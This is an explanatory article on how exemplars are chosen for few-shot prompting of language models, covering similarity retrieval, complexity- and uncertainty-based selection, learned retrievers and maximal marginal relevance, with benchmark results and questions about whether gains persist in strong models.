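# Exemplar selection for few-shot prompting, and whether its gains persist in strong models

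## What are exemplars, and why does the choice of them matter?

A language model is a program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to continue a passage, called the prompt. In few-shot prompting, the prompt includes a few solved examples of a task before the question to be answered. These examples are called exemplars, or "demonstrations" in many papers, and exemplar selection means deciding which ones to use. Researchers began studying it seriously around 2021, when swapping one handful of examples for another could change a model's accuracy by many percentage points. It is less clear whether the choice still matters for models that solve most of the same problems without examples.

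Few-shot prompting became prominent with OpenAI's GPT-3. Until then, the usual way to fit a model to a task was fine-tuning, which means training it further on thousands of labelled examples and so changing its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) kept the weights fixed and put the task into the prompt, an approach they called in-context learning. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with a zero-shot prompt (an instruction and no exemplars), 68.0% with a one-shot prompt (one exemplar), and 71.2% with a few-shot prompt (as many exemplars as would fit). "Learning" may be too strong a word, since Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model picks up a new task from the prompt or recognises one it encountered in training. Much of the later dispute about exemplars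 concerns this question.

### One problem, three prompts

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a school problem about apples to illustrate their method. In shortened form, a zero-shot prompt for it is just the problem:

> A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many apples does it have? Answer:

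A one-shot prompt puts a solved problem in front:

> Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans with 3 balls in each. How many balls does he have? Answer: 11.
>
> A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many apples does it have? Answer:

The model in their illustration answered 27, which is wrong. The third version changes only the exemplar's answer, which now includes the working:

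> Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans with 3 balls in each. How many balls does he have? Answer: Roger starts with 5. Two cans of 3 make 6. 5 + 6 = 11, so the answer is 11.
>
> A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many apples does it have? Answer:

With this prompt, the model wrote out its own intermediate steps and reached the correct answer, 9. Such steps are called a chain of thought.

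A prompt can also elicit reasoning steps without exemplars. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to a prompt with no exemplars and compared the result with the other formats. They tested a 2022 descendant of GPT-3 on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems.

| Prompt | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
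| Zero-shot | 10.4% |
| Eight exemplars, answers only | 15.6% |
| Zero-shot with "Let's think step by step" | 40.7% |
| Eight exemplars with chains of thought | 48.7% |

Most of the gain came from getting the model to write out its steps, which a five-word instruction was enough to do. Exemplars with worked steps added another 8 points. Exemplars without them did little, and the model scored 15.6% whether it was given two or eight.

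### Pools, queries and similarity

Some vocabulary makes the selection problem precise. The query is the test question. The pool is the collection of solved examples from which the exemplars come, often a benchmark's training set. A k-shot prompt holds k exemplars. In the notation of *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025), the pool is a set $\mathcal{D}$ of pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, each a question with its answer, and the model draws its answer to the query $x$ from

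$$\hat{y} \sim p_{\mathrm{LM}}(\hat{y} \mid d_1, d_2, \dots, d_k, x), \qquad d_i \in \mathcal{D}.$$

The weights of the model stay fixed, so the only thing a selection method controls is the list $d_1, \dots, d_k$.

A method can fix that list once for a whole task (task-level selection) or choose a new list for every query (per-query selection). Wei and colleagues used task-level selection, writing eight exemplars by hand and using them for every arithmetic benchmark but one. A fixed list takes less compute because the computer can process the exemplars once and reuse the stored result, an advantage that *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) notes. Per-query selection lacks this advantage but can match the exemplars to each query.

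Matching needs a measure of how alike two texts are, and nearly all methods get it from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually hundreds or thousands of them, that a separate model, the encoder, computes from a text. Training pushes the encoder to give texts of similar meaning similar lists. If each list is an arrow in space, the standard measure of likeness is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

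$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

The numerator of the cosine multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator multiplies their lengths, so the result depends only on direction. For $u = (3, 4)$ and $v = (4, 3)$, the numerator is 24 and each length is 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. For $u$ and $(4, -3)$, the numerator is 0, so the cosine is 0. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

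Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, select exemplars by their similarity to the query. They embed every question in the pool ahead of time, embed the query when it arrives, and put the k highest-scoring pool questions into the prompt with their answers. The score depends on what the encoder has learned to treat as similar, which may not be what helps the model answer. For a query about apples that needs subtraction, the encoder may score an apple problem that needs a percentage above a train-ticket problem that needs subtraction.

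### Why selection became a research subject

Early models could take only short prompts. GPT-3 had a limit of 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and Brown and colleagues typically fitted between 10 and 100 exemplars into that space. Fewer fit when the exemplars were longer. Liu and colleagues wanted 64 exemplars for each TriviaQA question but had room for only 10. Researchers therefore had to choose which exemplars to include, and they could not try every possible set. A pool of 7,500 problems contains about 2.5 × 10²⁶ different sets of eight, even before counting the orders in which each set could appear.

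The choice of exemplars also affected accuracy. When Liu and colleagues drew five random sets of exemplars for a sentiment task, GPT-3's accuracy ranged from 86.9% to 95.8%. They then tested GPT-3 on 100 factual questions, using as exemplars either the ten pool questions nearest to each one or the ten farthest from it. The nearest gave 46.0% exact matches and the farthest 31.0%. With only 100 questions, the size of that gap is a rough estimate, but much of the later work built on the idea of choosing nearby exemplars.

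*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) suggests that such swings come partly from biases in the model. Zhao and colleagues gave a small version of GPT-3 four exemplars of a sentiment task and changed only their order. Accuracy ranged from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. The model favoured answers that appeared often or late in the prompt. One prompt gave "Positive" a probability of about 62% even when "N/A" replaced the review. Part of the benefit of a good set of exemplars for these models therefore came from cancelling a bias rather than teaching the task.

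Even then, accuracy on math word problems seemed less sensitive to the choice of exemplars. Wei and colleagues drew three random sets of eight exemplars from GSM8K's training problems, and these performed about as well as the eight they had written by hand. Accuracy varied somewhat between sets, but every set with chains of thought beat the prompt without them by a wide margin. The largest figures for sensitivity come from classification, and it would be a mistake to assume they apply equally to reasoning tasks.

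### What an exemplar can convey

A single exemplar can carry several kinds of information. It shows the output format, such as a bare number after the word "Answer". In a classification task, it shows the set of possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative" but not "mixed" for reviews. Its question shows what kind of input to expect. If it includes working, it shows a reasoning procedure. It can also supply a fact the model lacks. For example, little training text exists for Bemba, so an English sentence with its Bemba translation may supply a word that the query needs. A model may need only one of these kinds of information.

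Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested whether models learn a task from the input-label pairs in their exemplars. They ran six language models, each with two ways of computing a prediction, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, normally with 16 exemplars, and replaced the correct labels in the exemplars with random ones. If the models were learning the task from the pairs, accuracy should have collapsed. In nearly all cases it fell by between 0 and 5 points, and the models still did much better than with no exemplars.

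Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the real inputs with random sentences from an unrelated corpus lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups that Min and colleagues tried. Replacing the real label names with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly from the input. Prompts that held only inputs or only labels did about as well as prompts with no exemplars, or worse. Min and colleagues think the models had already learned in training how, for example, a review relates to its sentiment, and that the exemplars mainly showed which task this was and what an answer looks like.

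As its authors acknowledge, the finding is an average, and it covers classification and multiple choice, not tasks in which the model writes out a solution. On one dataset of financial phrases, random labels lowered one model's score by nearly 14 points.

For reasoning, the closest evidence from that period comes from Wei and colleagues, who varied their own exemplars. Showing only an equation before the answer helped little on GSM8K. Showing a row of dots as long as the equation, to test whether the model just needed more room to compute, did no better than plain exemplars, and neither did putting the reasoning after the answer. Reasoning in words before the answer did help. But Kojima and colleagues got most of that gain by adding one sentence to the prompt, and a model that writes out its steps unasked has less to gain from being shown how. Exemplars also reliably convey format, but this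 benefit can be partly illusory because scoring software finds answers more easily when they are in the expected form.

### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence on reasoning comes from four benchmarks. GSM8K, from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), has about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve, 7,500 of them for training. MATH, from *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. AIME is an American contest for strong high-school students, with 15 problems in three hours and whole-number answers from 0 to 999; the test set in *AIME 2026* combines that year's two exams into 30 problems. GPQA has 448 four-way multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts in the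 field score 65% on it, and skilled outsiders with more than half an hour of web access per question score 34%, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026).

GSM8K, MATH, AIME and GPQA no longer separate the leading models. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) reports that models took about three years to pass 90% on GSM8K, that OpenAI's o1 was almost perfect on MATH in December 2024, and that xAI's Grok-3 scored 93.3% on the 2025 AIME as soon as it came out. The evaluation company Vals AI has stopped running new models on AIME, and its *AIME* (2026) lists a top score of 98.13%. The company has also retired GPQA Diamond, the hardest 198 questions of GPQA. Its *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists a top score of 95.45%, with the first seventeen models within about three points, or six questions, of one another. Lower scores on that list range from the 80s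 to below 40%, so GPQA is still informative about smaller and older models. To test frontier models, the maths evaluation platform MathArena has moved to questions from new research papers (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, *Beyond Benchmarks*, 2026).

Exemplar selection cannot add five points to a score of 98%, so a null result on GSM8K with a current frontier model may not be evidence about exemplars. A gain measured in 2022, when models scored 50% or lower on the same benchmark, may have depended on that room for improvement.

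### The question in two parts

Here, a model is strong on a task if it already scores high without exemplars, so the same model can be strong on GSM8K and weak on research mathematics. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) note in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* that most selection methods and findings come from work on earlier, weaker models. When they tested newer models, they found little gain from exemplars in mathematics.

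A selection method can beat random selection every time and still do worse than a prompt with no exemplars. Liu and colleagues compared nearest-neighbour exemplars with random ones, which does not test whether zero-shot prompting would have done as well. Kojima and colleagues pointed out that Wei and colleagues had not reported zero-shot scores. We therefore need to know whether exemplars help a strong model at all and, if they do, whether it matters which ones are used.

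## How do methods pick exemplars one at a time?

The simplest way to choose exemplars is top-k selection, which scores every example in the pool and puts the k highest-scoring ones into the prompt. The methods differ only in how they score examples. Most use an example's similarity to the query (per-query selection), a few ignore the query (task-level selection), and others train a model to do the scoring.

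### Similarity to the query

BM25, a formula from search engines, measures how many words two texts share. It adds up a contribution from each word $w$ of the query $q$ that also occurs in the example $e$:

$$\mathrm{BM25}(q,e)=\sum_{w\in q}\mathrm{idf}(w)\,\frac{f(w,e)\,(k_1+1)}{f(w,e)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,|e|/\bar{\ell}\right)}$$

Here $f(w,e)$ is the number of times the word occurs in the example, $|e|$ is the example's length and $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length in the pool. The factor $\mathrm{idf}(w)$ is large for words that few examples contain. The constant $k_1$ (unrelated to the number of exemplars) sets how quickly repeats of a word stop adding to the score, and $b$ sets how much the score drops for long examples. In the cafeteria problem, the word "cafeteria" would add a lot and "how" almost nothing. BM25 is fast and needs no training, but it doesn't account for synonyms, so "canteen"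 and "purchases" in an example would add nothing to its score for a problem that uses "cafeteria" and "buys".

Liu and colleagues used embeddings to retrieve the exemplars most similar to each test input. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 answered 28.6% correctly with 64 random exemplars and 41.6% with the 64 nearest neighbours. On IMDB film reviews, accuracy rose from an average of 88.0% over five random draws to 92.0% with nearest neighbours. The results also depended on the encoder. On TriviaQA, neighbours from a general-purpose encoder did slightly worse than random exemplars (57.5% against 59.2%), but neighbours from an encoder with extra training in comparing sentences scored 62.4%.

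This method suits factual questions unusually well, because a neighbouring question may share the query's answer. On Natural Questions, copying the answer of the nearest pool question, without using GPT-3, was right 24.0% of the time. Neighbours can also show what kind of answer a question calls for. When given random exemplars, GPT-3 answered that the Dewey decimal system came from the Library of Congress. When given neighbours about where names and formulas came from, it correctly answered Melvil Dewey. Accuracy also rose as Liu and colleagues enlarged the pool from 1,000 to 70,000 examples, since a larger pool is more likely to contain a close match.

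The neighbour of a math problem rarely contains its answer, so reasoning tasks are a harder test. Ye, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Complementary Explanations for Effective In-Context Learning*, ran that test with three measures of similarity. The first was the cosine between embeddings. The second was BERTScore, which compares texts token by token. An encoder gives each token its own embedding, which depends on the words around it. Each query token $q_i$ then takes its best match among the exemplar's tokens $e_j$, and the reverse:

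$$R=\frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\cos(q_i,e_j),\qquad P=\frac{1}{|e|}\sum_{j}\max_{i}\cos(q_i,e_j),\qquad F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

$R$ is high when the exemplar covers everything in the query, and $P$ is high when the exemplar contains little else. The usual BERTScore is $F$, which combines the two.

Their third measure scores a pool question $q_i$ by the probability $p_{\mathrm{LM}}(q \mid q_i)$ that a large language model would continue it with the query $q$. This requires running the model on every pair of query and pool example. Ye and colleagues put the cost of comparing 500 queries with 500 examples at $500 at the GPT-3 prices of the time.

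Each query got eight exemplars from a pool of 512. The table shows accuracy, averaged over four pools, for code-davinci-002, a 2022 descendant of GPT-3 with extra training on code. ECQA has multiple-choice commonsense questions, and in E-SNLI the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

| Score | GSM8K | ECQA | E-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 64.6% | 74.7% | 74.9% |
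| Embedding cosine | 65.4% | 74.9% | 74.8% |
| BERTScore | 66.7% | 75.9% | 75.6% |
| Probability of the query | 65.8% | 76.8% | 81.6% |

On GSM8K, the best score was about two points above random selection, compared with 13 on Natural Questions. Ye and colleagues attribute the poor results of embeddings to the small pools. Pool size may be part of the reason, but BERTScore and the query probability found better exemplars in the same pools.

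### Scores that ignore the query

When exemplars for a reasoning task must include worked steps, per-query selection requires someone to write out those steps for the whole pool before the first query arrives. A task-level method needs written solutions only for the few examples it selects.

In *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2022) propose using the examples with the most reasoning steps, where a step is one line of the solution. Their eight GSM8K exemplars averaged 9.0 steps, against 3.4 for the handwritten exemplars of Wei and colleagues. For datasets without solutions, they chose the longest questions and wrote solutions to them. On GSM8K, choosing exemplars by number of steps instead of at random raised the score of text-davinci-002, another 2022 descendant of GPT-3, from 49.7% to 55.4%, and that of code-davinci-002 from 60.4% to 66.6%.

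The largest gain they report, 18 points for code-davinci-002 on the MathQA benchmark, is measured against a handwritten prompt whose problems did not come from MathQA. Using random MathQA problems instead raised accuracy from 29.3% to 40.5%, and choosing complex ones raised it to 47.3%, so complexity accounts for about 7 of the 18 points. On MultiArith, where code-davinci-002 was already close to perfect, random exemplars did slightly better than complex ones (97.3% against 95.8%).

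Problems with more steps also make longer prompts, which could explain the gain. To check, Fu and colleagues compared eight exemplars of nine steps with 24 exemplars of three steps, so that both prompts held 72 steps. On 200 held-out GSM8K problems, the eight complex exemplars gave 58.5% accuracy and the 24 simple ones 51%. The eight longest exemplars gave 57%, or three fewer correct answers than the eight with the most steps, so on GSM8K the experiment barely distinguishes the effect of steps from that of length. On MathQA, the exemplars with the most steps led by much more, 42.5% to 31%.

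In 2022, choosing complex exemplars helped only fairly capable models. The smaller Flan-T5, with 11 billion parameters, scored 21.0% on GSM8K with either complex or random exemplars. Researchers have since retested the rule on more capable models.

Model uncertainty is another score that needs no query. It comes from active learning, a branch of machine learning that studies which data are most worth labelling. In the method of Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Active Prompting with Chain-of-Thought for Large Language Models*, the model answers each of up to 1,000 pool questions ten times, and the score measures how much its answers vary. One version, disagreement, is the number of distinct answers divided by the number of attempts. The other is entropy, which also depends on how evenly the attempts are spread:

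$$H=-\sum_{j}p_j\ln p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the share of attempts that gave answer $j$. Suppose ten attempts at a problem produce one answer six times, another three times and a third once. Disagreement is 3/10 and entropy is about 0.90. If the split is eight, one and one, disagreement is still 3/10 but entropy falls to 0.64, because the model nearly always gives the same answer. A person then writes solutions to the questions with the highest scores, eight of them for GSM8K, and these serve as the exemplars for every query.

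Diao and colleagues call the result Active-Prompt. In their main experiments they also sample 40 answers to each test question and take the most common one, which raises accuracy by itself, so the fair baseline is randomly chosen questions with the same annotator and the same voting. Code-davinci-002's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 78.6% with that baseline to 82.2% when questions were chosen by disagreement and 83.4% when they were chosen by entropy. Averaged over eight reasoning benchmarks, the gain was about two points. The paper reports a single figure for random selection, with no spread across draws, so it is hard to say how much of the gain a luckier random set would have matched. Replacing the annotator's solutions with the better-written ones that come with GSM8K raised accuracy from 82.2% to 84.0%, half the gain from selecting by disagreement.

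Text-davinci-002 showed a much larger gain on GSM8K, from 63.9% to 73.2%, when its exemplars were questions on which code-davinci-002 had been uncertain. When text-davinci-002 chose its own exemplars and answered without voting, it scored 48.4%, compared with 46.9% for the handwritten prompt. Diao and colleagues interpret the transfer between models as a sign that uncertainty depends largely on the question. Neither they nor Fu and colleagues include a zero-shot prompt in their main comparisons.

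### Learning the score from a model

All the scores so far rest on a guess about what makes an exemplar useful. In *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning*, Rubin, Herzig and Berant (2021) measured usefulness directly and trained a retriever, the Efficient Prompt Retriever (EPR), to predict it.

Training starts from a set of questions with known answers. For each question $x$ with answer $y$, the method looks for other examples that would help a model produce $y$. Testing every example with every other is impractical, since 44,000 training examples make about 1.9 billion pairs. BM25 therefore narrows the search to 50 candidates whose answers resemble $y$, which is possible only because the correct answer is known during training.

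A language model then labels the candidates. Rubin and colleagues used GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters. It reads one candidate $e$ followed by the question $x$, and the candidate's score is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer:

$$s(e)=p_{\mathrm{LM}}(y \mid e, x).$$

The five highest-scoring candidates become positive examples and the five lowest become negative ones. The negatives are difficult cases because their answers also resemble the right one.

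The next step is contrastive training, which teaches an encoder to place helpful exemplars near a question and unhelpful ones far from it. EPR has two encoders, $E_X$ for questions and $E_P$ for exemplars, and the similarity of a pair is the product $\mathrm{sim}(x,e)=E_X(x)^\top E_P(e)$. For each question, training minimises

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(x,e^+)}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(x,e^+)}+\sum_{j}e^{\mathrm{sim}(x,e_j^-)}},$$

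where $e^+$ is a positive example and the $e_j^-$ are negatives, some of them borrowed from other questions in the same training batch. If the positive has similarity 2 and a single negative has similarity 0, the loss is about 0.13. With the two values swapped, it is about 2.13. Training adjusts the encoders to bring this number down.

At test time, EPR does not use the correct answer. It retrieves exemplars as nearest-neighbour selection does, but uses its own two encoders and scores candidates with the product above. It adds exemplars until the prompt is full, with the best match next to the query.

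Rubin and colleagues tested EPR on three tasks that turn English into a formal notation. MTOP, for example, turns "call Zoey's wife" into a nested command built from labels such as CREATE_CALL. When GPT-Neo both labeled the retriever's training data and answered the questions, EPR reached 64.2% on MTOP, against 57.0% for the best competing retriever and 7.3% for random exemplars. On BREAK, which splits a question into a list of simple steps, EPR reached 31.9%, against 26.0% for the best competing retriever and 1.7% for random exemplars. A retriever trained on GPT-Neo's labels also worked for larger models. On MTOP, it raised GPT-3 from 54.8% with the best competing retriever to 62.6%, and Codex (the family that includes code-davinci-002) from 60.6% to 66.1%.

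The simpler scores ranked differently here than in the experiments of Ye and colleagues. On BREAK, BM25 (26.0%) beat sentence embeddings (21.6%), and the probability of the query reached only 7.7%. To limit computation, Rubin and colleagues computed that probability for just 200 random examples per query, which probably left out most of the useful ones.

EPR's main results include no zero-shot baseline. Zero-shot accuracy on these tasks would probably be close to zero, because a model cannot guess an invented notation. Much of the benefit came from copying. On MTOP, 84.5% of the outputs had the same structure as one of the exemplars, and 71.6% of those were correct, compared with 23.4% of the rest. EPR's results are strong evidence that retrieval helps when the prompt has to teach a notation, but they are not direct evidence about mathematics. Later methods have built on EPR's retriever,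 including CEIL (2023), which chooses whole sets of exemplars.

### Two selectors from 2026

Wang and Jia (2026), in *Meta-Sel*, replaced the neural retriever with something far cheaper. Their task is intent classification, which means matching a message such as a bank customer's request to one of a fixed list of intents. Here an exemplar is probably useful if it has the same label as the query, so Meta-Sel learns to predict that. It computes two numbers for each pair of texts: $\mathrm{sim}$, a cosine based on shared words with rare words weighted up, and $r$, the ratio of their lengths. Logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, then estimates the probability of a shared label:

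$$s=\sigma(w_1\,\mathrm{sim}+w_2\,r+b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting the weights on 18,000 pairs takes less than five seconds on one processor core.

The fitted weight on similarity was between 6.5 and 16.9, and the weight on length was close to zero. Since $\sigma$ does not change the order of the scores, Meta-Sel ranks the pool almost exactly as word similarity alone would. Accordingly, in the ablation on the banking dataset, Qwen3-8B scored 92.3% with Meta-Sel and 91.9% with similarity alone, a difference within the noise.

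Wang and Jia tested five open models with 4 to 20 billion parameters on four datasets, and included a zero-shot baseline that asks for step-by-step reasoning. On banking requests, Llama2-7B scored 2.1% with random exemplars and 81.1% with Meta-Sel. GPT-OSS-20B, the largest model, gained much less, from 83.9% to 92.3%, and scored 79.7% zero-shot. On CLINC150, a dataset with 150 intents, GPT-OSS-20B scored 84.6% with Meta-Sel, below both its zero-shot score of 88.2% and its 91.6% with random exemplars. Wang and Jia suggest that texts with similar wording but different labels confused the model. The size of the gains is in some doubt, because two baselines, both described as randomly drawn labelled examples, gave Qwen3-8B very different scores on CLINC150, 67.6% and 85.4%.

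Another selector uses Jev, a "decision model" that gives a probability to each of several possible decisions. Song, Li and Xu (2026), in *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?*, used two open models of this kind, JEV with 9 billion parameters and NeoJev with 4 billion. For each query, they retrieve the 20 nearest neighbours by embedding, ask the decision model whether each would be a useful exemplar for classifying the query, and rank them by the probability of "yes".

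Running the decision model 20 times per query is slow, so Song and colleagues trained a small neural network to imitate it. The network takes the embeddings of the query, the candidate and the candidate's label, and learns to reproduce the decision model's probabilities and to put pairs of candidates in the same order. They use the same network for all tasks and answering models. The method goes a little beyond plain top-k selection because it scores combinations as well as single examples. It builds up to the final four exemplars by keeping the best four partial combinations at each step.

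The table shows average accuracy on five text-classification datasets with four exemplars.

| Model that answers | Nearest neighbours | Selector trained on JEV | Selector trained on NeoJev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 59.7% | 62.6% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 73.4% | 77.1% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.5% | 78.9% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.4% | 82.1% | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 84.0% | 85.0% | 85.8% |
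| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 86.2% | 86.6% |

The gains are 3 to 4 points on the two smallest models and less than 2 on the two strongest. The nearest-neighbour figure for Llama-3.1-8B is 78.5% here but 74.8% in the appendix, a difference larger than any gain for this model in the table.

Song and colleagues report zero-shot scores for the four smaller models but not for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash, the models for which the value of exemplars is most in doubt. On average, the smaller models scored lower zero-shot than with exemplars. But on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences to label positive or negative, both Llama models did best without exemplars. Llama-3.1-8B scored 97.1% zero-shot and 94.7% with four nearest neighbours as exemplars.

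### Near-duplicates

Top-k selection scores each example independently of which others are already in the prompt. If the pool contains five rewordings of one good example, all five score high and go in. A better score would not fix this if it still rated each example separately. Ye and colleagues make this objection to nearest-neighbour selection in particular.

Wang and Jia prove that their method of taking the k highest-scoring examples is the best choice if one exemplar with the right label is enough for a correct answer and the exemplars' chances of having that label are independent. The independence assumption fails when exemplars are near-duplicates. Suppose each of five exemplars has an even chance of having the right label. If the chances are independent, at least one exemplar has it with probability $1-0.5^5$, or about 97%. If the five are rewordings of one another, they all have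 the same label, and the probability is only 50%.

EPR can pick redundant exemplars. For the query "Give the code of the airport with the least flights", its top exemplar was "What is the code of the city with the most students?" and its second was "Return the code of the city that has the most students." The two have identical answers, so the second took up prompt space and added almost nothing. Rubin and colleagues were aware that EPR learns from candidates scored one at a time, while the model that answers the query receives them together. They left the interaction between exemplars to future work.

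## How does maximal marginal relevance avoid redundant exemplars?

Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) picks exemplars one at a time and lowers a candidate's score if it resembles an exemplar already picked. In Rubin and colleagues' example, once MMR picks the first airport question, the near-copy loses much of its score, and MMR can pick a different question instead.

Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) comes from document retrieval. In *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, Carbonell and Goldstein (1998) proposed ranking documents by "relevant novelty" instead of relevance alone, to improve searches that return many documents with the same content, such as news stories that repeat the same background. In a pilot study with five undergraduates, four chose MMR over the standard ranking for a search task. The paper also used MMR to pick sentences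 for summaries, and the share of relevant sentences did not fall significantly when novelty was given more weight. These results suggest that people dislike repetition in search results, but repetition might not affect a language model in the same way.

### The rule

Let $q$ be the query, $\mathcal{D}$ the pool and $S$ the set of exemplars chosen so far. MMR next adds the candidate

$$\underset{e\,\in\,\mathcal{D}\setminus S}{\arg\max}\;\Big[\lambda\,\mathrm{sim}(q,e)-(1-\lambda)\max_{s\in S}\mathrm{sim}(e,s)\Big],$$

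which is the one with the highest value in the brackets. The first term rewards similarity to the query. The second subtracts the candidate's similarity to whichever chosen exemplar it resembles most. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. At $\lambda=1$ the penalty disappears and MMR becomes top-k selection, and at $\lambda=0$ the query no longer counts. The first pick is the query's nearest neighbour for any $\lambda$ above 0, since there is nothing yet to compare it with.

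Suppose candidates A, B and C have similarities of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.70 to the query. A and B are nearly the same question, with a similarity of 0.95. C has a similarity of 0.30 to A and 0.35 to B. MMR takes A first, and then scores the other two:

| Candidate | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.5 × 0.88 − 0.5 × 0.95 = −0.035 | 0.8 × 0.88 − 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.514 |
| C | 0.5 × 0.70 − 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.8 × 0.70 − 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.50 |

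With $\lambda=0.5$ it picks C. With $\lambda=0.8$ it picks B, as top-k selection would. The switch happens at a $\lambda$ of about 0.78.

The maximum in the formula matters once the prompt holds two or more exemplars. Suppose the prompt already holds A and C, $\lambda$ is 0.5, and B is compared with a fourth candidate, D, whose similarity is 0.60 to the query and 0.50 to both A and C. B still scores −0.035 because it is so similar to A, so D is selected with a score of 0.05. *The Role of Diversity in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models* (Xiao, Zhao and Huang, 2025) uses a variant that subtracts the average similarity instead of the maximum. B's average similarity to A and C is only 0.65, which raises its score to 0.115, so B is selected over D even though it nearly duplicates A.

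### Do different exemplars combine?

Ye and colleagues proposed MMR for selecting exemplars with worked solutions. They wanted to avoid wasting prompt space, and they suspected that a model could combine reasoning steps from separate exemplars. They tested this second idea before testing MMR.

Ye and colleagues used a toy task of joining the last letters of two words, so that "Bill Gates" gives "ls". They blanked out the letter-finding step in some exemplars and the joining step in others. Text-davinci-001, an early instruction-trained version of GPT-3, scored 21.5% when every exemplar lacked the letter-finding step, 68.0% when every exemplar lacked the joining step, and 82.0% with half of each. Its successor, text-davinci-002, scored 100% with all three prompts, so the mixture could not improve its score.

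The other test used GSM8K. Ye and colleagues collected problems solved with only addition and problems solved with only multiplication, then tested models on 1,150 problems that need both. Each prompt had eight exemplars, and the mixed prompts had four of each kind. The figures are averages over four random draws.

| Model | Addition only | Multiplication only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B (Meta) | 6.8% | 4.7% | 7.0% |
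| GPT-3 (davinci) | 13.5% | 17.2% | 18.9% |
| text-davinci-001 | 14.1% | 16.7% | 18.2% |
| text-davinci-002 | 50.3% | 50.1% | 52.0% |

The mixture scored highest with all four models, which is some evidence that exemplars complement one another. But it never beat the better single-operation prompt by more than 1.7 points, or about 20 of the 1,150 problems. The experiment also omitted an obvious comparison, exemplars that use both operations in one solution. If those had scored higher still, the results would have favored choosing exemplars closer to the query over making them differ from one another.

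### What MMR added

Ye and colleagues tested selection on three of the strongest models of 2022, again using eight exemplars and four pools of 512, as in their comparison of similarity scores. The table shows the gain from relevance (nearest neighbours by BERTScore over random exemplars) separately from the gain from diversity (MMR over nearest neighbours).

| Model | Benchmark | Random | Nearest | MMR | From relevance | From diversity |
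|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-001 | GSM8K | 16.3% | 18.5% | 19.4% | +2.2 | +0.9 |
| | ECQA | 53.6% | 54.6% | 56.3% | +1.0 | +1.7 |
| | E-SNLI | 47.2% | 53.7% | 53.9% | +6.5 | +0.2 |
| code-davinci-002 | GSM8K | 64.6% | 66.7% | 68.2% | +2.1 | +1.5 |
| | ECQA | 74.7% | 75.9% | 78.1% | +1.2 | +2.2 |
| | E-SNLI | 74.9% | 75.6% | 77.8% | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| text-davinci-002 | GSM8K | 48.8% | 51.0% | 52.0% | +2.2 | +1.0 |
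| | ECQA | 71.9% | 72.8% | 73.7% | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| | E-SNLI | 75.1% | 78.7% | 78.2% | +3.6 | −0.5 |

On GSM8K with code-davinci-002, MMR beat random selection by 3.6 points, with 2.1 from relevance and 1.5 from diversity. Across all nine comparisons, relevance added about 2.3 points on average and diversity about 1.1. MMR beat nearest neighbours in eight of the nine, though gains of about one point are small enough to need a significance test.

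In their introduction, Ye and colleagues report larger gains for text-davinci-002, which come from using the probability of the query, instead of BERTScore, as MMR's similarity score. In their tables, this version of MMR beat random selection by 4.0 points on GSM8K, 3.4 on ECQA (3.9 in the introduction) and 8.6 on E-SNLI. Diversity contributed 0.8 of the 4.0 points on GSM8K and none of the 8.6 on E-SNLI, where the nearest neighbours by the same score reached 83.9% and MMR reached 83.7%.

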